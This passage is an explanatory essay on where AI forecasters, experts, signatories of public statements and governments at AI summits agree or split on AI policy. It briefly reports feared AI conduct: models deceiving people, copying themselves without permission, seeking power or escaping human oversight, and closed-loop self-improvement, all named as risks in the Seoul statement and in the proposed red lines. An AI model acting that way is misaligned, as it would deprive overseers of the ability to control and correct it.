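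The testing may still have been worthwhile. A test can correct a mistaken belief before anyone is hurt, whereas the duellists find out who was right only when one of them is dead. In this example, the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 52. The evidence also remains available to people who never signed the letter, including legislators and customers. By then there may also be trained testers with access to the models, and opponents would have to act to remove them. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the two men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden. Testing, likewise, can be a good idea for reasons unrelated to what either supporter hopes to gain.

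The bet also depends on how much each of them would dislike an unwelcome result. A campaigner who learned that the models were safe could turn to a more pressing danger, and an executive who learned of a flaw could fix it before it injured a customer. If each valued the unwelcome result at even 0.2 instead of −2, both would want testing whatever the result, and the executive would still support it after the first failure. One way to find out which kind of agreement they have is to ask both, before the law passes, what they would do if the result went against them.

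Legislators can also write the method, the pass mark and a minimum number of tests into the law, which makes it harder for the loser to blame the test or cancel the next one. They would have to do so before the first result, while the campaigner and the executive both still expect to win.

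## What do opposed camps agree on when they are asked?

The campaigner and the executive are fictional, but two real camps put their agreements in writing in November 2025. Their joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points that both accept despite their opposite expectations.

It grew out of a two-day workshop hosted in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended with Kapoor and the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for points about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then talked further with both camps and wrote a first draft, which the others rewrote until they were satisfied it represented their views.

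The result is more believable because they began by looking for disagreement rather than trying to look friendly. But people who draft a text together tend to write sentences vague enough for everyone to accept, so the wording of each point matters.

### The eleven points

Several points depend on the term "strong AGI". The authors use it for AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply.

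| Shared point | Kind of claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast | Under strain |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Conditional forecast | Stands |
| 3. Most existing benchmarks will soon saturate | Forecast | On course |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Forecast | The timing is no longer shared |
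| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Forecast | Stands |
| 6. AI alignment is unsolved | Present fact, with a research priority | Stands |
| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Policy | Stands |
| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | Policy | Stands |
| 9. Governments must build the capacity to follow AI | Policy | Stands |
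| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Judgement about effects | Stands |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one | Policy | Stands |

Some of the forecasts commit their authors to very little. The authors think it *possible* that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with that. None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

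Point 2 is nearly true by definition, since a system that does everything better and more cheaply than people would certainly be unusual. But in agreeing to it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this to happen, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from long contact with the real world and could not be developed in a laboratory alone.

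Point 8 is the most detailed policy. It would require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and have independent auditors evaluate their systems both during training and at the end of it. It would also strengthen protection for whistleblowers and create a safe harbour for independent safety researchers. This goes further than SB 53, which requires no audits. The authors name these measures but do not say how large a model must be to require an audit, what counts as failing one, or who would punish a developer that failed.

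Both camps would want these measures whichever camp turned out to be right. The authors say transparency is useful even if AI never improves itself and strong AGI never arrives. That makes the agreement sturdier than the bet that the campaigner and the executive made on compulsory testing.

People can also agree on a point for different reasons. All the authors think that nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence, and that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to provide much of the protection. The *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important. They also think it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that this is safe.

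The list omits a pause, a licensing scheme and a ban on open-weight models. These measures would require large sacrifices, so the break-even rule predicts that people with such different estimates of the danger will disagree about them.

### The forecasts a year later

The shared forecast about dates was fragile from the start. Between April and November 2025, the median dates for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, from 2031 to 2033 for Larsen and from 2031 to 2035 for Lifland. These shifts allowed them to agree, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

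A year later their organisation expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That forecast contradicts the claim in point 4 that AI in early 2029 will not be able to discover new science independently, because AI that can replace the best human researchers must already make discoveries, at least about AI. The forecast alone does not contradict the date in point 4, because a superhuman AI researcher covers only one occupation and so is not strong AGI.

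TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all tasks, is the closer match for strong AGI. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Anyone near the top of that range has clearly abandoned the shared date. Someone at 35% has too if they think TED-AI would have at least a 23% chance of arriving during 2028, given that it hadn't arrived earlier. A 23% chance would bring their total to about 50% (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.23). All this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

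Point 1 is harder to judge. The authors expected AI to speed up research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so", because the work not yet automated would hold back the rest. They gave no number, so METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, may or may not count as dramatic. The *AI 2027* authors also allowed that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrived. If SAR comes first and research then accelerates sharply, they can say this was the exception they had in mind.

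Narayanan does not think the recent figures mean an intelligence explosion is close. In September 2026 he wrote about a chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated, and distinguished several things that readers had conflated: delegating a task, automating it, automating the whole process, making faster progress, and self-improvement. He cites software as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep the work that nobody can specify as a task.

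The forecast about benchmarks has done better, as the saturation of Anthropic's tests shows. Narayanan and Kapoor had disagreed with *AI 2027* about how much high scores would mean. They doubted that such tests measure the ability to do a job, while *AI 2027* described a smaller gap between scores and that ability and treated some benchmarks as important evidence about automated AI research. The evidence from inside OpenAI and Google supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the size of the gap. Naam suggests in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap exists partly because tests that a computer can mark select for clear-cut tasks.

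### Has either side withdrawn a policy?

Neither camp appears to have withdrawn a policy point, although both have taken stronger positions on matters the essay left out. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), Lifland called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. None of this conflicts with audits or disclosure. It is in slight tension with point 10, since a pause would delay useful products, but people could keep using existing models.

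Narayanan and Kapoor have moved in the opposite direction on emergency powers. In May 2026 the Knight Institute published their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It responds to a writer who thought AI's economic effects were normal so far but its cyber and biological risks were not, and who wanted governments to be able to restrict what companies release. They set out the drawbacks of such powers and prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand an attack or accident. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they say getting policy right is important "for the democratic process to work more generally".

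Narayanan has gone further on self-improvement than the joint essay, whose point 11 concerned secrecy. He now argues that full self-improvement, a closed loop that leaves people too few points at which to intervene, is a more important and more workable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He doubts that the loop would lead to superintelligence, but wants to regulate it because people could lose control of the process. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

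This brings Narayanan closer to the AI Futures Project on what to regulate, but not on when. Lifland wants to stop work that he thinks will fully automate AI research within months. Narayanan expects the research to keep needing human checkpoints and wants to preserve them. A rule requiring those checkpoints might satisfy Narayanan but seem far too weak to Lifland.

Point 11, which calls for information about capability trends and safety methods to flow quickly from companies to the public, has also had its first practical test. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that a company can accept outside evaluation while refusing much of the publicity that makes it useful to everyone else.

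### Kokotajlo and Erdil on a pause

Kokotajlo had found common ground before with an opponent, Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, the two discussed four requirements for frontier developers that centred on disclosure and whistleblowers. A more demanding measure came up in a conversation in late November 2026.

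This time Kokotajlo spoke with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who used to help run Epoch AI. Their host, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that he had expected a debate, but the two agreed much more than he thought they would. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within about three years, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

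Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over the "software-only singularity". In this version of the intelligence explosion, a company's computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, and all the gains come from using them more efficiently. The feedback loop continues through many factors of ten of improvement before it fades, and might deliver ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident in this. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Once it does, he expects the other weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly.

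The gap used to be much wider. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil, who has the longer timeline, recalled that he and Kokotajlo were about a factor of ten apart in a November 2023 dialogue. He said some of his predictions had since proved too conservative, notably about mathematics. His timeline has shortened quickly. On an earlier episode with Patel, he was still arguing that AGI was three decades away, but his median for full automation is now 2040.

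Both men think the remaining difference in probability is not huge and that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty on superintelligence. Under the break-even rule, preparing for such a treaty is worthwhile at both 20% and 50%.

Yet Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel headed the episode with one argument for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause would be expensive, and governments would have to maintain it against pressure from companies, investors and rival states. If most voters had not yet seen anything frightening, support might collapse, and a second pause would be harder to get.

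An invented example shows how this argument can divide people who accept the same facts about pauses. Suppose a pause now would remove 30% of all the danger ahead, while a pause in a year's time, with the public behind it, would remove 60% of whatever danger was left. Let *a* be the chance of an explosion in the coming year and *b* the chance of one later. Pausing now prevents more when

0.3(*a* + *b*) > 0.6*b*,

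which simplifies to *a* > *b*. Someone who puts *a* at 35% and *b* at 20% should pause now, which prevents 16.5 percentage points of risk against 12 for waiting. Someone who puts them at 5% and 15% should wait, which prevents 9 points against 6.

In this example, the timing of the danger matters more than its total probability. If new evidence raised the second person's total from 20% to 50% but left the chance for the coming year at 5%, they would still prefer to wait. Evidence about the next twelve months could therefore end the dispute about a pause, even though evidence about whether an explosion is possible might not affect it. The example also assumes that people will understand more in a year. They may not, and if a later pause would work no better than an early one, there is no benefit to waiting.

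The two also disagree about how well future AI systems would treat people once they outnumbered and out-thought them, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. So even if they agreed on the odds of an explosion, they would disagree about how bad it would be. Erdil works for a company that a pause would restrain, but he doubted short timelines before he took the job.

### Surveys that ask about measures

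Six authors and two podcast guests are too few to show what experts in general would accept. Surveys reach more people, but few include questions about what anyone should do about AI. Most are about when it will arrive.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is an early exception. The researchers asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil-society groups whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. Fifty-one (55%) replied. On average they agreed with every statement, and all but one (98%) agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits.

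The near-unanimity is striking, but the researchers chose whom to invite, and they were likely to pick people who already worked on AI safety or governance. The statements were also general. An expert could agree that developers should commission audits of powerful models without deciding which models are powerful, what the auditor may see or what happens after a bad result. Nobody had to choose between measures or say what they would give up for one. On average, staff at AI companies agreed with the statements more than other respondents did, which suggests that the measures as worded did not threaten those staff much.

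In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge how well each of 27 measures would reduce particular risks. The respondents included specialists in discrimination, democracy and critical infrastructure as well as AI safety and weapons. Three measures received more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk: incident reports combined with sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 40% of the experts also included each of these in their preferred combination of measures.

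The lower figures are more informative than the 98% because people were judging whether a measure would work, not just whether developers should do it. The mix of specialists also matters, because experts on discrimination and experts on weapons can pick the same audit without settling which harm is worse, though they will still have to decide what the auditor looks for.

The largest samples come from the surveys with the vaguest questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. This was a broader group than the other two surveys reached. Roughly 70% wanted AI safety research to be prioritized more. Wiener's office had cited this kind of finding in support of SB 1047. All three surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face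 and METR's work at Anthropic, so they cannot show whether expert support for stronger measures grew in 2026.

### Three public statements

Signing a public statement is riskier than ticking a box in a survey, because colleagues, employers and customers can see the signature. Three well-known statements on advanced AI called for very different things.

| Statement | What signatories asked for | What they left open | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
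|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | How to compare a new system's power with GPT-4's | Did not sign |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Every measure | Signed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | Who judges the consensus, and who enforces the ban | Did not sign |

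The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the pause letter. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They asked all developers to pause immediately and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree. No leading developer paused in response, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

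People refused to sign for opposite reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thought it asked for too little and wrote in *Time* that the world should shut such work down. LeCun and Ng thought a pause would hold back useful research. A refusal alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether the person thinks AI is dangerous.

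Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, objected to the letter's priorities. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise criticised the letter for favouring speculative dangers over real ones.

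Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, issued a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that proposed no specific measure. This time Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but LeCun did not. Narayanan, with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, questioned whether extinction was the urgent problem and argued that the people who control a technology are usually the greater danger.

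The one-sentence warning still had political effects. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded within two weeks with proposals for governing AI globally. But he presented the warning as the view of AI's scientists and experts as a whole, mistaking the signatories' agreement on one priority for a consensus on the facts. Fisher and Severini object that this glossed over deep divisions, including the basic one over whether AGI will transform society at all.

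Fisher and Severini also note that treating transformative AI as certain can give people a reason to race, if they believe that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage. An executive can sincerely sign a warning about extinction and conclude from the same belief that a safer company should build it first.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again asked for a measure, in its Statement on Superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it, as did people who seldom agree, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The three heads of AI developers who had signed in 2023 did not sign this statement. Dean Ball complained that the demand was too vague to turn into policy.

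The company heads thus signed the only statement that required no particular action from them. Three cases cannot prove that they rejected the others because of what those would have required, and Altman's complaint about technical detail may have been sincere. But their views about the facts do not explain the pattern well, because they had publicly accepted that AI might cause extinction and still declined to support a ban on building the systems most likely to cause it. They could reply that a ban would give the lead to less careful developers, which is an argument about the ban's effects.

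By contrast, few politicians from either party stood to lose money from a ban on superintelligence, and each could support it for their own reasons. Similarly, none of the measures in the joint essay from the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps would cost either camp much. People seem less deterred from signing by disagreement about the future than by the prospect of losing money.

The objection about present harms is partly about attention, which is hard to measure, and partly about content. A statement that mentions only extinction gives an official no reason to check hiring software. The objection about content applies less to the shared policies in the joint essay, because auditors and whistleblowers can expose discrimination as well as danger. But the policies would have this effect only if the law required auditors to look for discrimination.

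### Could scientists build a consensus on purpose?

Fisher and Severini complained that politicians had read a consensus into a statement that did not contain one. Bommasani wants scientists to build a real consensus. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it, which people often confuse. Universities and companies produce the evidence and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but he argues that nobody has an established process for forming a consensus. AI summits are too political, and smaller groups of like-minded authors cannot speak for the field.

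His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet in working groups and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms, each tied to a stated likelihood, and may record dissent and alternative interpretations. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

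For AI, he proposes that NeurIPS start small, with a standing working group, a one-year trial of a special track for policy papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. One of his test questions is which evaluations of AI models count as state of the art. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to use such evaluations, but researchers have not agreed which ones qualify. An answer would help regulators whether they expect AGI next year or never.

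Bommasani argues that people who disagree about fundamentals can still want the same tools, such as better ways to measure AI, and can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before they agree on the answer. His example is the marginal-risk test for open models, although people who accept this test can still choose different baselines, as California's two bills showed. One objection is that AI researchers are too divided and that a consensus statement would hide this. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first.

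Fisher and Severini give a reason to expect some divisions to remain however much of this work is done. They argue that people disagree about the future of AI largely because they hold different beliefs about how technology has changed in the past, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and whether a machine can be intelligent at all. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed". A conference of computer scientists has no special authority on these matters, and Fisher and Severini want a broader idea of who counts as an expert.

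Bommasani's proposal withstands this criticism if it stays narrow. He picks topics that depend on scientific expertise and leaves out questions such as whether now is a good time to regulate. Recording dissent also helps prevent a false impression of unanimity among people who read the full report, but it does less for those who hear only the headline, as Guterres' response to the extinction statement suggests. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS's heavy reliance on AI industry money is another weakness, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

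The lack of a process matters most for the October 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift their ban only after "broad scientific consensus" on safety. They did not say who would decide when that consensus had been reached. If researchers had to reach it by argument, as IPCC researchers do, a small group of determined sceptics could keep the ban in force for decades. If a majority vote were enough, the result would depend on who could vote, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build the next ones.

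## Why did governments agree at some AI summits and split at others?

Governments can pass laws and fund institutions, so their signatures could matter more than those of scientists or company heads. Between November 2023 and February 2026 they held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and a different group of governments signed each time. China signed at all of them except Seoul, while the United States and Britain refused to sign only at Paris.

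The Paris statement said far less about the dangers of AI than the two earlier statements, both of which the United States and Britain had signed. If technical disagreement explained the split in Paris, one would expect the statement to have made strong claims about those dangers.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Representatives of 28 countries and the EU attended the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, from the most capable models. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined a year later.

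People with very different estimates of the danger could accept the word "potential." The governments also acknowledged that nobody fully understood what these models could do and treated this as a reason to study the risks urgently.

The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write "respective" policies, which could differ from country to country. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but imposed no obligations on anyone.

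Several institutions nevertheless came out of the summit. The United States announced there that it would create an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). Britain launched its own institute, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced it a week earlier, so the declaration did not cause it. Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international review of the science. The summit mainly gave governments a deadline and an audience for things some of them already wanted to do.

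### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul agreement was more specific, and fewer governments signed it. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They backed cooperation between national AI safety institutes and, in an annex, stated their ambition to form an international network. The network first met in San Francisco that November.

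Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further on the second day. Their statement, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

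The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which AI risks would become severe if nobody reduced them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this an agreement to develop shared thresholds. The ministers themselves stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign their statement (MLex, 2024). The British account gives no reason. The leaders' declaration included a commitment to democratic values and support for a code of conduct from the G7, which China does not belong to. Those passages might explain why China did not sign the declaration, but the ministers' statement contained neither. China may have disagreed about the risks, although it had accepted the warning about catastrophic harm six months earlier.

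The Chinese company Zhipu.ai was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government announced that, in the extreme, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined before that summit.

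This was a diplomatic achievement, because competitors from China, the United States and the Gulf accepted the same promise while experts disagreed about how close the danger was. *New voluntary commitments*, which reproduces the text, shows that the companies allowed for that disagreement by describing the science as still evolving and leaving room for their methods to change with it. But the promise was voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds.

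### What the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Their priorities were wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

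One short paragraph of the statement deals with safety. In it, the signatories praise the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They do not mention catastrophic harm, weapons, loss of human control, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. They also do not mention the International AI Safety Report, the review led by Bengio, whose first full edition came out less than two weeks before the statement.

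The summit did start some work. A group of founding members launched an incubator for public-interest AI projects, and the signatories welcomed an observatory to study AI's energy use. France also announced more than €109 billion of investment in its AI sector, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU governments approved the statement in only a day or two, before the summit began.

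Most governments signed again despite the change of subject. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had signed in Seoul, 21 also signed in Paris nine months later, although the Seoul text discussed AI that might escape human oversight and the Paris text did not. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was.

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the statement but did not sign because it found the text unclear on global governance and weak on national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with.

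In April Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government would have removed from the Paris declaration, and the minister, Lord Vallance, promised to write to her, as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records. In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from Lord Effingham by repeating the government's February explanation almost word for word. She named no passage, but noted that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so sustainability was probably not why Britain declined to sign the declaration.

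The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign, as the Law Gazette noted. The best evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, though he was describing his government's policy, not explaining the refusal. According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), he wanted light regulation, AI free of ideological bias, growth that helps workers, and American technology to be the world's "gold standard". The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials had objected to the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI".

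The next table sets these positions beside the text.

| Government | Complaint or priority | What the Paris statement contains | Subject of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Too little "practical clarity" on global governance | A call for "global reflection" and support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel, but no rules | International governance |
| Britain | Avoids harder questions about national security | Civil uses of AI only, and nothing about weapons | National security |
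| United States | Too much regulation could kill the industry | No regulation, though AI should take "international frameworks" into account | Effects of regulation |
| United States | American AI should lead, and authoritarian suppliers are dangerous | Support for open models and for avoiding market concentration, with China among the signatories | Competition and security |
| United States | AI should be free of ideological bias and censorship | References to gender equality, linguistic diversity and the integrity of information | Values |

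### Did technical disagreement cause the split?

Neither government mentioned timelines or the probability of a catastrophe. The closest either came to a factual claim was Vance's warning, quoted by the BBC, that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Economists could study this forecast of a policy's effects, but the Paris statement imposed no regulation, so even a perfect study would not have settled whether the United States should sign.

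A better argument for the technical explanation is that Vance may have thought the dangers were exaggerated. Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports him saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Someone with that view would object to a text full of warnings, but the Paris statement had hardly any. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues Cofone and Green welcomed its move away from the earlier focus on existential threats. A government that thought AI fairly safe had less to object to in Paris than at Bletchley Park or Seoul.

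The timing also points to politics. The United States signed in Seoul under President Biden but refused in Paris under President Trump, who had taken office three weeks earlier. The change of administration explains the reversal better than any discovery about AI in that period. Competition with China had also become more urgent. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model in January, and Nvidia's shares had fallen by 17%. Vance told the summit that countries using cheap technology from authoritarian states would be "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. His speech suggests that the United States wanted the world to buy American systems, which would have given it a motive to avoid a declaration in favour of open models and against market concentration, though American officials never confirmed this.

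Britain's complaint accurately describes the text. Yet a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) explains that the Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI, as the statements from earlier summits had. Britain signed those earlier statements, but they dealt with biological weapons and loss of control, so its disappointment with the Paris text was reasonable. Its refusal to sign is still puzzling, because the text was non-binding and Britain agreed with much of it but wanted it to go further.

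Relations with Washington are an obvious possible reason for Britain's refusal, but Downing Street denied this and said the decision was about Britain's own interest. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. This shows that some British companies saw an advantage in refusing, but it doesn't show that ministers acted for that reason.

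Technical disagreement may have influenced how much the organisers included about safety, but it does not explain why Britain and the United States rejected the final text. Britain wanted more on security and governance, while the United States opposed the kind of international regulation that a stronger text might have contained. Changing the draft to satisfy one government could have made it less acceptable to the other.

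### Agreement returns in New Delhi

A year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (Bhavsar, 2026, *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*). Its first 88 endorsers were 86 countries and two international organisations (Business Today, 2026, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*). The total later rose to 91.

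The New Delhi declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all. Greater Kashmir (2026) lists its seven themes as democratising AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, AI for science, access for social empowerment, human capital, and "resilient, efficient & innovative" systems. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that the principles are voluntary, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) points to an emphasis on national sovereignty.

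The technical disputes were still unresolved when the two governments returned, which is further evidence that those disputes had not driven them away. It is less clear why they came back. The declaration's lack of legal force cannot be the reason, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The emphasis on growth and sovereignty probably suited Washington better, and the word "efficient" may have been easier to accept than a promise to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". Britain's change is harder to explain. Voluntary principles do not obviously provide the "practical clarity" on governance that Britain had found lacking in Paris, so either that objection mattered less by 2026 or it had never been the whole reason.

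Governments reached this wide agreement by promising very little. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". India's technology minister said the country had secured more than $250 billion for infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. With the focus on benefits, a government could join without deciding whether the hazards were real.

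### What the scientists agreed

While governments focused less on the risks, scientists kept writing joint texts about them. The most official is the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, and independent researchers write it with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments can comment, but the writers decide what goes in.

Where experts disagree, the writers mostly describe the competing views and the gaps in the evidence, and they recommend no policies. This lets people from countries with opposed policies contribute to the same document. The drawback is that readers often don't learn how many experts hold each view.

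The 2026 edition, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, describes three plausible paths for AI progress by 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. This is a fair summary of the field, and METR's later findings at Anthropic lend some support to the third path without ruling out the others. But knowing that all three are plausible gives a minister little help in choosing between a cheap precaution and an expensive one. It also lets people cite a possible speed-up to justify regulating or a possible slowdown to justify waiting.

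The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) avoids disagreement about AI facts and timelines by focusing on what to study, since people with opposite timelines can want the same research. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American developers and Chinese universities, met in Singapore in April 2025. They sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release.

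The participants also looked for research that competitors could safely share. Rival aircraft makers share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. Similarly, a method for checking whether an AI model is deceiving its users could help everyone without giving any company much of a lead. But other safety research also makes models more capable, so companies have less reason to share it.

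Senior Chinese and Western scientists, such as Bengio, Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have jointly asked for more at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare jointly for emergencies and to require developers to show that their systems stay within such limits.

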